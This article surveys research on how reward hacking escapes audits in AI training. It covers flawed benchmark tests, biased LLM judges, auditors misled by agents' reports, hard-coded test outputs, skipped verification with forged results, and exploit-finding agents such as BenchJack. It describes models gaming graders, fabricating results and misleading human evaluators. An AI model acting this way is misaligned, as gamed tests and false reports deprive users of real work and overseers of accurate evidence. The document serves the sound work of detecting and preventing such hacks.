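### Tests and proofs that check the wrong thing

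Graders that contain no AI model can also mislead an auditor if the task contains a mistake. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024 after three software engineers independently reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 of these tasks, which its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

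In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One test imported a function by a name that the task description never mentioned, so a working fix with another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not specify. Such tests can reward shortcuts as well as reject correct solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later release of the software.

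The audit reveals little about tests that are too lenient, because it began with tasks that a model often failed, and lenient tests produce passes. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* comes closer to measuring this problem in SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of 731 tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher reviewed the flagged tasks, and teams of five engineers reviewed them separately. For 9.4% of the whole benchmark, the engineers most often chose lenient tests as the problem, while the AI-assisted review put the figure at 4.1%. Both figures may be too low, since neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

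An auditor gains nothing by rerunning a lenient test, as with the wrong patches in Rajan's data. Sometimes the test did not run at all. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes an agent leaderboard on which a grader never ran, but the resulting scores looked like any others.

A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a mathematical proof, which removes many opportunities for error. But it does not check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. Suppose someone wants a proof that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, but writes "or" instead of "and" in the formal statement. The statement then means only that there are infinitely many numbers *n* such that *n* or *n* + 2 is prime, which follows immediately from there being infinitely many primes. The checker would accept the proof, and any auditor who reran the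 checker would get the same result.

Something like this happened in late 2025 with a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, number 124 in an online collection. Aristotle, an AI system made by Harmonic, produced a proof that Lean accepted. The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that Erdős had left out a key condition in some of the papers that posed the problem, and that the version without it followed from a known result. Aristotle had correctly proved the statement it was given, but not the harder version that includes the condition. Such mismatches are common in the formal problems used to test AI systems. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) found discrepancies between the formal and ordinary-language versions of more than half the problems in one popular set. Some mismatches make a problem harder or impossible, but training on one that makes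 it easier would reward a proof that doesn't solve the intended problem.

### Judges and people with the same preferences

For tasks such as giving health advice, developers often have an LLM judge score answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in such a judge to see how a model would exploit them. One judge scored answers normally, and another added a bonus of 0.5 to any answer with a particular feature, such as self-praise or certain words. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with each of four biases on two sets of tasks. In six of the eight combinations, the model learned to collect the bonus, and its total reward kept rising while its normal score fell or levelled off.

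The researchers then tested the trained models on other benchmarks. One that had learned to praise itself while training on instruction-following tasks scored 23.7 on an instruction-following benchmark, compared with 33.3 for a model trained without the bonus. But on Arena-Hard, where another LLM compares answers, it scored 10.5 and the other scored 8.5, so an auditor who relied on Arena-Hard would have seen an improvement. The researchers suggest that the Arena-Hard judge may reward the same things as the biased judge, although they did not test this. The effect did not hold for a model that learned self-praise on health questions, which did worse on Arena-Hard than its unbiased counterpart.

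People can also be persuaded by a wrong answer, and training can make this more likely. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with rewards meant to reflect human approval. They then gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge each answer to reading-comprehension questions and programming problems. After training, the answers were more convincing but no more accurate. People accepted incorrect answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on programming. An auditor who gave similar people the same answers and the same time limit would probably get the same mistakes.

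Those models are now old. Hossain and colleagues report that developers increasingly use language models to supervise other models. An LLM judge can read more than a person can in ten minutes, but Wang, Hao and colleagues' experiment suggests that models also learn to produce answers that these judges rate highly. Human reviewers are still useful when they have more time and better access to evidence. The engineers who reviewed SWE-bench Pro could compare the tests with a reference solution, and they reported more than twice as many lenient tests as the AI-assisted review did.

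### Auditors who repeat what they are told

An auditor that uses a different model from the grader can still depend on the grader's verdict if that verdict is part of the evidence. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) simulated a supply chain in which six AI agents each handled one step and filed a report. Arslan introduced a fault at one of the first five steps, and a separate AI auditor had to work out which one. In 59.5% of the cases where the agents ran on GPT-4.1 Mini, none of them named the right step. An auditor that read the agents' reports in those cases found the right step 4.1% of the time, while guessing would have been right 20% of the time. The auditor was right 60.3% of the time when it read the raw records of the same cases.

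Arslan then deleted only the agent's suspected step from each report. When the agent had suspected the wrong step, the deletion raised the auditor's accuracy from 4.1% to 45.2%. When the agent had suspected the right step, it lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7%. Two more capable auditors, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, also did better without the wrong suggestions. In a second simulation, of a software delivery process, removing wrong suggestions helped even more, and removing correct ones did no clear harm.

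The auditor repeated false alarms too. When there was no fault but an agent had reported one, it blamed an innocent party in 34.4% of cases with GPT-4.1 Mini agents and 62.6% with Claude Haiku 4.5 agents. It made no allegations in 7,996 cases where there was no fault and every agent had stayed silent. Arslan concludes that the auditor raises almost nothing on its own. But silence was the right answer in those cases, so they cannot show whether the auditor would have detected a real fault that every agent had missed.

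Arslan studied fault-tracing rather than reward hacking, but an auditor who is told that a run passed its tests is in a similar position. An AI reviewer may also adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it reads. In either case, the reviewer could examine the raw evidence and record a judgment before seeing anyone else's conclusion.

An auditor trained by reinforcement learning can learn to fool its own grader. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) at Anthropic trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models. In one version, the auditor earned more reward the more concerning its findings looked. In another, it received an all-or-nothing reward for investigating models with a hidden behaviour planted in their instructions. Both versions led to reward hacking, in which the auditors manufactured alarming findings or stated conclusions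 they had not established.

Rosu and Wang got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same model, and by including models with nothing to find in half of the training. Their auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and 99.6 on a measure of avoiding false alarms. The auditors that hacked their reward mostly invented problems rather than overlooking real ones. A reward that favoured clean reports could instead lead auditors to miss real shortcuts.

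### What does an independent grader require?

The surest way to build graders that make different mistakes is to give them different evidence. Rajan's comparison with the reference fix worked because it ran the patches on new inputs. Arslan's auditor became far more accurate when it read the raw records. In both cases, the second check used information that had not been filtered through the first conclusion.

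Changing the model may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families instead of the same family reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. That share depends on each model's accuracy as well as the correlation, and the most different model may be less accurate.

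Hossain and colleagues got more independent judgments by mixing models of different ability. The errors of leading models and small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small judges to six leading ones made the panel statistically equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But the majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel.

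Majority voting may be the wrong way to use a weak but independent judge. Suppose such a judge wrongly accepts 30% of bad solutions, three times as many as the graders in the worked example. If its errors are independent of the training grader's, it will still catch 70% of rewarded shortcuts, while the more accurate but correlated grader catches 18%. The auditor would have to investigate the solutions the independent judge rejects, and many of those might be false alarms.

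To be independent, an audit also needs someone to work out afresh what the task asks for. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares two kinds of AI judge that score work against the same rubrics. The LLM judges repeated nearly all of the other judge's confident errors, even when instructed to pay attention to each criterion's scope and to words such as "not". The cause may be an overly literal reading, conventions missing from the rubric, or something else the judges share. A new model using the same flawed rubric could easily make the same mistake. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, the engineers had to form their own view from the problem, the tests and the reference solution before they saw the automated analysis. For a formal proof, a mathematician could translate the formal statement back into ordinary language and compare it with the original problem.

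Auditors can measure some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models about pairs of opposite claims, such as that one number is smaller than another and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The check misses cases where both accept only the false claim, because those answers are consistent. When the models answered in text, the check revealed 30% to 78% of the false claims both had accepted, depending on the dataset.

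The most direct test is to collect bad solutions that fooled the training grader and count how many the auditor's grader catches. This measures the sensitivity the audit needs, whereas estimates of missed cases that assume independent detectors can be badly wrong. Someone must first establish that the solutions are bad, and Afrin and Shihab recommend two outside measures of quality that work in different ways, such as an exact verifier and a judge that took no part in training. The collection can contain only shortcuts people have already recognised, so the grader may do worse on others.

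## How do small shortcuts inside real work escape notice and still get reinforced?

A model can do most of a task properly and take a shortcut on the rest. An auditor who has to label the whole run may reasonably call it honest, even if the run would have received no reward without the shortcut. Training then reinforces the shortcut along with the real work.

### Shortcuts a few lines long

Suppose an agent has to write a function that finds the shipping zone for a postcode. The task description says that the Isle of Man, where every postcode begins with IM, counts as offshore. The task's lookup table leaves the island out, and its tests include one address there, IM1 1AA. The agent submits this code:

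```python
def shipping_zone(postcode):
    if postcode == "IM1 1AA":
        return "offshore"
    try:
        return look_up_zone(postcode)
    except LookupError:
        return "mainland"
```

The function does a real lookup and returns the right zone for nearly every address. But the special case covers only the postcode in the tests, so addresses elsewhere on the island get the wrong zone. When the lookup fails, the last line returns the most common answer, which will often be right by luck.

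Neither the special case nor the default mainland rate is suspicious in itself. Programmers write special cases for real exceptions, and a company might want to ship to unknown postcodes at the mainland rate. To tell a shortcut from legitimate code, a reviewer has to reread the task description and work out what the code does with other postcodes.

Real examples can be just as hard to classify. *GSO* (2025) introduced a benchmark in which an agent has to speed up a real codebase without breaking it, with a human expert's patch as the target. Shetty and Jain (2025) describe several suspicious patches. In one task, a data library could read a continuous block of rows about 100 times faster than scattered rows. The expert's patch checked the whole list of row numbers before using the fast method, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's patch checked only the first, middle and last. If a user asked for rows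 0, 1, 2, 7 and 4, Claude's patch would return rows 0 to 4. The tests never included a list like that, so the patch passed.

In another task, GPT-5 had to speed up the exponential function in NumPy, a Python mathematics library. It stored the answers for all 65,536 values in half precision, a compact number format, in a lookup table and left other number formats as slow as before. Lookup tables are a normal optimisation, and a developer whose program used only half-precision numbers might be happy with this one. Shetty and Jain count it as a hack because it speeds up only the kind of call that some of the tests measured.

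A skipped check may be harder to spot because it leaves no odd line in the code. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step jobs such as cleaning data, training a model on it and reporting the model's accuracy. The largest group of exploits, 31%, involved skipping required steps, including verification, or forging the files those steps should have produced. One agent read the script that checked submissions, saw that it never loaded the trained model, and submitted plausible accuracy figures with an empty model file.

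### One verdict for a mixed run

A judge that gives each run a single yes or no has to decide how much a shortcut must contribute to the result before the run counts as a hack. If it flags only runs where the shortcut produced most of the result, it will pass the postcode function. If it flags every special case and fallback, it will also flag a lot of ordinary engineering. If a fifth of honest solutions contained a legitimate special case, the stricter judge would flag about 1,980 of 9,900 honest runs, four times as many as at the 5% false-positive rate that METR's staff could handle.

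If an audit checks only whether the agent did the task, "yes" is a fair answer for a run that is nearly all real work, so the audit misses the shortcut even though the transcript contains all the evidence. A more perceptive judge would not solve this by itself, but an audit that checked each special case and each skipped step could find the shortcut.

Thaman avoids part of the problem by scoring correctness and exploits separately. In one task, an agent running on o3 had to extract certain records from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight commands to do honestly. It found a file of precomputed answers and copied them using two commands. The run counted as both correct and an exploit. The models' exploit rates ranged from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

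The exploit labels came from fixed rules, such as one that flagged any agent that opened the folder of precomputed answers. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and found three false alarms, all borderline. A sample of 50 unflagged runs contained no missed exploits, but that is a small sample when exploits are this rare. Thaman also warns that the rules may miss new strategies. An LLM judge is more flexible, and Gabor and colleagues found theirs highly effective in unambiguous cases, but a correct program that also hard-codes an expected output is ambiguous.

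An auditor can measure how much a suspicious line matters by deleting it and running the grader again, much as Kezendirane undid suspicious actions in the order lists. The postcode function fails a test without its special case, so the reward depended on the special case. But deleting a legitimate exception would also make a test fail. To tell a shortcut from a legitimate exception, the auditor could run the function on another address on the island.

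### How training reinforces a small advantage

Suppose a model has some habit, such as adding special cases for visible tests, in a fraction *q* of its runs, and the habit raises the expected reward by Δ. If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, a habit that raises the pass rate from 50% to 55% has a Δ of 0.05.

The expected reward is *r* + *q*Δ, where *r* is the expected reward without the habit. Training adjusts the log-odds of the habit, ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)). When the log-odds rise slightly, *q* rises by *q*(1 − *q*) times as much, so the gradient of the expected reward is

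*q*(1 − *q*)Δ

In the simplest form of training, each step raises the log-odds by this amount times the learning rate. The habit spreads slowly while it is rare because *q*(1 − *q*) is small. Its log-odds rise fastest when it appears in half of the runs.

The table shows roughly how many steps this takes from a starting point of 5%, with a learning rate of 1. The last column shows how many runs with the habit, and how many without it, an auditor would need to detect the difference in pass rates. It assumes a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which are the usual statistical standards.

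| Effect of the habit on the pass rate | Δ | Steps to reach 50% of runs | Steps to reach 95% of runs | Runs needed in each group to detect the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 25% to 75% | 0.5 | 50 | 99 | 15 |
| From 50% to 55% | 0.05 | 497 | 993 | 1,600 |
| From 50% to 51% | 0.01 | 2,484 | 4,967 | 39,000 |

A habit with a tenth of the advantage takes ten times as many training steps to spread, but it still ends up in nearly every run. An auditor needs about a hundred times as many runs to detect the smaller advantage.

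Training reinforces whatever the better-scoring runs have in common, so it can reinforce a habit that nobody has identified. It is no more sensitive than an auditor, but it uses many runs at every step, and 497 steps of 128 runs each would use about 64,000. An auditor has to know what the habit is before sorting runs by whether they have it. Even then, if only 5% of runs have the habit, comparing them with the rest takes about 800 examples of it, or some 16,000 runs in total. The comparison can also mislead, because if the model adds special cases mainly on hard tasks, runs with that habit may pass less often than runs without it, even though the habit helps. Deleting the habit from finished runs and grading them again avoids this problem, but only for a habit the auditor has already noticed.

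The calculation assumes a single habit with no competitors, a constant advantage, no noise and no penalty. In real training, a model may become so good at the task that the habit no longer helps. A rare habit with a small advantage may also disappear by chance.

If flagged runs are penalized, even a weak audit could discourage a small shortcut, as long as its sensitivity to that shortcut isn't close to zero. Suppose an audit cancels the reward of every run it flags and never flags honest runs. A shortcut that raises the pass rate from 50% to 55% stops increasing the expected reward once the audit catches about 9% of its uses, because 0.55 × 0.91 is about 0.50. For a shortcut that raises the pass rate from 25% to 75%, the audit would have to catch two thirds of its uses.

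### Habits that spread without a direct reward

Training can reinforce a habit that didn't help earn the reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that a trait becomes more common in a model's outputs whenever training raises the probability of outputs with the trait more than it raises the probability of outputs without it. The change in the trait's frequency in one training step equals the covariance between the trait and the factor by which the step multiplies each output's probability. Biologists use the same formula, the Price equation, for traits under natural selection. A useless special case could spread this way if it tended to appear in otherwise good solutions.

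Soubki and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Most versions of the training included a hint in each prompt, such as "Another person suggested D". When the hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, changing a wrong hint had almost no effect on the trained models' answers. When the hints were right more often, some models learned to follow almost any hint, including wrong ones: one of three models at 50% hint accuracy, and two of three at both 75% and 90%. Models trained without hints answered 99% of the questions correctly, so the models that followed hints could have learned to do the arithmetic instead. The different results from the same settings also suggest a role for chance, which the calculation above leaves out.

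A developer who watches only the score might not notice a shortcut becoming more common. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes experiments in four controlled environments. In some of them, a model's normal score held steady or improved while its use of a hidden shortcut increased. A habit that works in many environments may also spread even if it starts out rare. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model of reasoning about how to get reward, in which a rarer pattern of reasoning can still dominate if the training is varied enough.

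Small shortcuts might also lead to larger ones. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, ask why models trained to imitate examples sometimes pick up a trait that developers had tried to filter out of those examples. One of their seven hypotheses is that mild examples of the trait escape the filter and lead the model to show more obvious forms of it. They did not establish this, and for two of the three traits they studied, the main cause was the model that had written the examples.

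### How many optimisation hacks pass the tests?

Shetty and Jain tried to count the hacks that GSO's tests had missed. They gave GPT-5 each patch along with the tests, the expert's patch and a rubric for telling an improvement from a hack. They asked for several verdicts on each patch and took the majority. On average, this detector labelled 30% of a model's attempts as hacks. The correctness tests rejected some of these, but 18% of all attempts were hacks that passed. For reasoning models such as o3, that figure was as high as 30%.

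Most of these hacks would not have counted as successes on the benchmark, which requires at least 95% of the expert's speedup. At that threshold, the share of hacks fell to between 1% and 5%. GSO's leaderboard now has a column that adjusts for hacks. If a developer used these tasks for training, rewarding any speedup that passed the correctness tests could reinforce many more of the hacks than rewarding only speedups that matched the expert's.

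To tune the detector, Shetty and Jain reviewed hundreds of the hacks it had flagged, but that review can't show how many hacks the detector missed. The detector might also flag a legitimate but unusual optimisation, because it compares each patch with the expert's.

Another benchmark, SWE-fficiency, checks for programs that behave differently when they detect a speed test. *PerfAgent* (2026) reports that this check missed the most common hack its researchers saw, which was saving a result on the timing loop's first pass and reusing it on later ones. The check did catch programs that switched versions, so the researchers combined it with GSO's detector, which was better at catching reuse. Reusing saved results is a standard way to speed up software, but it becomes a shortcut here because the timing loop repeats the same calculation more than a real user would.

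Optimisations that work only under test conditions may be common. An earlier study by the developers of SpecBench, a benchmark for coding agents, gave three 2025 models 43 tasks in which they had to speed up small programs for graphics chips. The agents could see how fast each program ran in isolation, but not how much it sped up the training of a complete AI model. In 73.8% of cases, the program ran faster in isolation but did not speed up training. The researchers call all of these cases reward hacking, which is probably too broad, because an honest improvement to one component may make no difference if something else limits the speed of the whole.

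### Features that work only separately

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar comparison to larger projects. Agents worked from written specifications to build 30 systems, ranging from a data parser to an operating-system kernel whose reference version has about 110,000 lines. The visible tests checked features one at a time, while the held-out tests combined the same features without adding requirements. The reference version of each system passed both sets. Zhao and colleagues measured reward hacking as the difference between the agents' pass rates on the two sets.

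The agents passed nearly all the visible tests in most settings, but Claude Code's average pass rate on the held-out tests was roughly 43 to 48 points lower. One agent built a database in which each type of query worked on its own. It passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, partly because it couldn't group results by a column from a second table. Larger projects tended to have larger gaps. The gap at the 90th percentile grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference code, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

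Deliberate exploits were rare. In one, an agent assigned to write a C compiler stored the expected outputs of the visible test programs in a 2,900-line table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. An earlier attempt had produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but the search program managing the attempts selected the table because it scored higher on the visible tests. Reinforcement learning with the same tests would favour the table for the same reason.

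Most of the gap came from features that didn't work together and from neglected edge cases. A reward based on the visible tests would reinforce an unfinished database as much as a finished one. Still, it seems harsh to call the unfinished one a reward hack, since the agent may have done its best.

A program can also lack behavior that its tests don't check. Zhao and colleagues tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. Its developers had used a standard suite of more than 900 valid programs, and it passed them all. On SpecBench, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all of the difference came from invalid programs that the compiler accepted but should have rejected, such as one that defines the same variable twice.

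Adding tests of combined features to the visible set had mixed results. The gap for one database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap for the C compiler task grew by 25 points. A small gap doesn't rule out small shortcuts. For example, the postcode function would pass any held-out tests that didn't include another Isle of Man address.

### Patterns across many runs

One odd special case may look like ordinary engineering, but the same one in hundreds of runs would suggest a habit. To find patterns like this, an auditor has to compare runs. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* (Stein, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes Meerkat, a tool that groups similar transcripts, then has an AI agent search the groups for transcripts that break a rule, either individually or together.

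Meerkat helped most when the evidence was spread across transcripts. Some of the tests involved a person who split a harmful project into requests that each looked innocent. In one set of biology cases, harmless transcripts outnumbered harmful ones 100 to 1. A monitor that read each transcript separately had an average precision near 0, on a scale where 1 means that every harmful transcript ranks above every harmless one. Meerkat reached 0.142, which is still low.

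Meerkat's advantage was smaller for reward hacking, because monitors that read one transcript at a time already did fairly well. The tests may understate the value of comparing runs, since they used hacks that were each a violation on their own. Meerkat was not tested on habits that look innocent in each run.

Stein and colleagues also used Meerkat on real results from CyBench, a set of cybersecurity puzzles. They found cheating in 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4%), about four times as much as earlier audits reported. People confirmed these cases, but nobody had labelled all the runs, so the number that Meerkat missed is unknown. Some of the increase may come from using a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, rather than from comparing transcripts.

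A single search can easily miss a pattern. On one difficult misuse case, Meerkat succeeded in one of ten attempts at its lowest reasoning setting and in five of ten when it used 13 times as much reasoning. Its grouping step can also fail. When Stein and colleagues added text that scattered related transcripts across different groups, average precision fell from 0.10 to 0.01. A coding habit that appears in many unrelated tasks might be scattered in a similar way, even if no one is trying to hide it.

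## Can an audit find kinds of exploit that nobody has thought to check for?

An audit can find some kinds of exploit that nobody has listed if it includes an open-ended search, in which an attacking agent tries to earn the reward by any route other than doing the task. A search that finds nothing rules out only the exploits that agent was able to find. The model in training may find others, because it may search differently or get better at searching.

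### What a checklist covers

Wang and colleagues drew BenchJack's eight classes of flaw from reported cases of reward hacking, and checked by hand that the classes covered every case in their review. They then turned the classes into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for people who build benchmarks. The table gives an example of each class from the benchmarks the team audited.

| Class of flaw | Example |
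|---|---|
| No isolation between agent and grader | SWE-bench Verified ran the tests in the agent's own container |
| Answers within the agent's reach | NetArena's public code repository held all 5,000 answers for one group of tasks |
| Grader runs the agent's text as code | AgentBench's grader executed part of the agent's answer |
| Instructions to an LLM judge | WebArena pasted the agent's answer into the judge's prompt with nothing to separate the two |
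| Weak text matching | On many WebArena tasks, a list of every number from 0 to 999 counted as a correct answer |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | MLE-bench did not record a failure when a submission crashed the grader |
| Trust in files the agent can change | FrontierSWE read the reward from a file the agent could write |
| Excessive permissions | AgentBench gave one container control over the host machine's other containers |

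The list works well for the flaws it covers. BenchJack reported 219 of them in ten popular benchmarks, and its exploits got nearly perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving any tasks.

That count doesn't show that eight classes are enough. BenchJack's instructions tell the agent to look for each class in turn and label every flaw with one of the eight, so the agent would either leave a ninth kind of flaw unreported or give it the closest label. Some classes are broad enough to cover almost anything. "Gaps in the scoring logic", for example, would include errors that nobody has thought of yet, but the name gives an auditor little idea where to look.

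Model developers also build defences from experience. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on a model for command-line work, describes rules its developers wrote to block agents' actions after observing hacks. Such defences can fail against a new version of an old trick. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes training teams of AI agents that share a reward. One task was to write a C compiler. The developers knew that an agent might store the right outputs for the public test programs, so they also graded each compiler on copies of those programs with different names and spacing. One agent built a table of outputs that ignored names and spacing. It matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best honest compiler scored 289.

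### What an attacking agent adds

BenchJack goes beyond its checklist because its exploits have to work. It revises each one to pass as many tasks as possible, and it can combine flaws that are harmless on their own. To search for hackable tasks, Bercovich and colleagues also relied on agents that were trying to cheat.

Wang and colleagues then gave each exploit to a second coding agent and had it patch the benchmark. Almost all of the original exploits stopped working. But when BenchJack searched the patched benchmarks, it found new exploits, and the hack rate (the share of tasks an exploit can pass) had fallen by more than half on only four of the ten benchmarks. An auditor who tested the patches by rerunning the old exploits would have thought nearly every benchmark was fixed. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the benchmarks that were still exploitable, which included SWE-bench Verified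 and Terminal-Bench. If the agent and the grader run in the same process, for example, a patch blocks one exploit but leaves many others possible.

AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro held up better than the other benchmarks. The researchers patched these four and attacked them again, for three rounds. The hack rate fell each round, ending below 10% on all four and at zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

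A rate of zero here means only that BenchJack found no more exploits. Its instructions asked for one simple exploit that worked on as many tasks as possible, so even at a rate of 8%, a different exploit might pass other tasks. For benchmarks that lacked a working default agent, the instructions also ruled out memorised answers and downloaded files, which are common shortcuts in real runs. Both the attacker and the agent that wrote the patches ran on Claude Code, so a flaw that Claude Code tends to miss could survive every round, for the same reason that two similar graders accept the same bad solution.

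Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes using a "hack agent" to search training environments for exploits after the developers had deleted leaked solutions and blocked network access. The agent, guided by examples of earlier hacks, found many exploits that this cleanup had missed and that the developers had never seen in training. They fixed these and repeated the search until the agent could not find a successful exploit in any environment, then trained on the environments. Audits during training still found hacks, although the share of runs with a confirmed hack stayed below 2%. Each training batch held about 25,000 runs, so even 1% would be 250 runs with a confirmed hack per batch. An AI grader cancelled the rewards for the hacks it confirmed, but the 2% figure excludes any that it missed.

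Training is a very thorough search for exploits. The developers of *Avalon-M1* audited their environments before training, then examined between 10,000 and 100,000 runs every one to three days during it. They made 305 fixes in 114 environments. Some of these addressed crashes or broken tasks, but many of the kinds of problem they list, including kinds of reward hack, were first found in training runs rather than in code review.

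One of the developers' checks looked for large groups of runs with exactly the same score, which required no list of exploits. In a task to write an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for programs that run in web browsers, 53 of 225 runs scored exactly 28.74. A program that printed "error" for every input earned that score, which was 75% of the best legitimate score. The developers also reconstructed the three best submissions in each environment and checked what they did. Methods like these can expose a new exploit if it earns a high score. They are less likely to expose a small shortcut, which may not produce a distinctive score or reach the top three. They also work only after the exploit has earned its reward, unless the developers delay the training update until the check is done.

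### Do models find exploits they were not trained on?

Training an attacker on known exploits might help it find unknown ones. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tested this in *Investigating reward hacking*. Its researchers assembled about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, with a vulnerable grader for each type. They fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 of the types, then tested them on the other 13.

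| Model | New exploits used when told to look for them | New exploits used when not told |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | about 35% | about 25% |
| Qwen 3 32B | about 35% | under 5% |

Experience with some exploits helped the models find others, but they still missed about two thirds of the new ones, even though every problem contained a hint. These are small models, and a leading model would probably find more. But fine-tuning mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find when prompted, so the 35% may overstate how much training expanded the range of exploits they could find. The table also shows that two models can be equally good at finding exploits on request and differ at least fivefold in how often they use them unprompted, so an attacker's success rate is a poor guide to what another model will do in training.

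A later EleutherAI study tried to measure a model's tendency to use an exploit while that was still too rare to observe. If a model exploits a flaw once in a million attempts, an auditor would need about a million attempts to see it happen. Importance sampling is a way to make a rare event common and then correct for having done so. The researchers gave the model the opening words of some reasoning that led towards an exploit, let it finish, and estimated the exploit rate as

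average of *E* × *p*/*q*

Here *E* is 1 if the attempt ends in an exploit and 0 if it doesn't, *p* is the probability that the model would have written the opening itself, and *q* is the probability that the source of the openings would write it. That source was a copy of the model that the researchers had fine-tuned on exploits. If *p* is one in a million and *q* is one in a hundred, each attempt that ends in an exploit counts as one ten-thousandth of an exploit.

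They tried this at several stages while training GPT-OSS 20B to imitate exploits, and compared the estimates with the results of ordinary attempts, usually 64 per problem. At the first stage, the model exploited the grader in 0.029% of attempts, and the estimate was about 100,000 times too low. That measurement rests on only two exploits, but at a later stage, when the true rate was 0.45%, the estimate was still about 90,000 times too low. The estimate came within a factor of six only when the model exploited the grader in 6.6% of attempts, and an auditor could have seen exploits that frequent without the estimate.

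The estimates were too low because the openings came from a model that meant to cheat, while most exploits early in training were closer to accidents. When the true rate was 0.45%, the reasoning in 62.5% of the 56 successful exploits contained no word such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass". The model had reasoned normally and happened to write code that exploited the flaw. When the rate reached 6.6%, only 16.7% of exploits lacked such words. A search that starts from an intent to cheat can therefore miss exploits that a model finds by accident, and those could be the first to earn a reward in reinforcement learning.

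The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. The trend over the first few stages perfectly separated the types of exploit that later exceeded 10% of attempts from those that did not. But the test was easy, because nearly all the cases that did not exceed 10% came from models that had never trained on exploits. EleutherAI concludes that the method can't yet be used to certify that a training run is unlikely to produce reward hacking.

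### Can the finds so far show how much is left?

Ecologists surveying a forest face a similar problem when they want to know how many species they have missed. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, uses the number of species seen only once to estimate the chance that the next organism observed belongs to a new species. Suppose an attacker has found 400 exploits, an auditor has sorted them into classes, and 12 of the classes contain a single exploit. The chance that the next exploit belongs to a new class is about 12/400, or 3%.

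To see why, take the 400 exploits and set them aside one at a time. An exploit would have been new to the other 399 only if nothing else shared its class, and that is true of 12 of them. In general, let *p*ᵢ be the probability that any given find belongs to class *i*, and let *f*₁ be the number of classes that appear exactly once in *n* finds. Class *i* appears exactly once with probability *np*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding these up and dividing by *n* gives

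expected value of *f*₁/*n* = Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

Each term on the right is the probability that class *i* is missing from the first *n* − 1 finds and appears in the next. The sum is therefore the probability that the next find belongs to a new class.

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied this method to fuzzing, which means running software on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see if any cause a crash. He treated each path that an input takes through the software as a species. After 12 hours of fuzzing an image library, 447 paths had appeared only once in 63.6 million inputs, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, it was below 1 in a million. No input had crashed the library, and a crash would count as a new species, so these figures were also approximate upper limits on the chance that the next input would cause one.

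Reward-hacking audits have few finds from which to estimate the chance that the next one will be of a new kind. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a limit on the error of the Good–Turing estimate of this chance, and the limit holds however the finds are distributed among kinds. With 400 finds and 95% confidence, the limit is about 26 percentage points, so if the estimate is 3%, the true chance could be as high as 29%. The error will often be much smaller, but this limit doesn't guarantee that.

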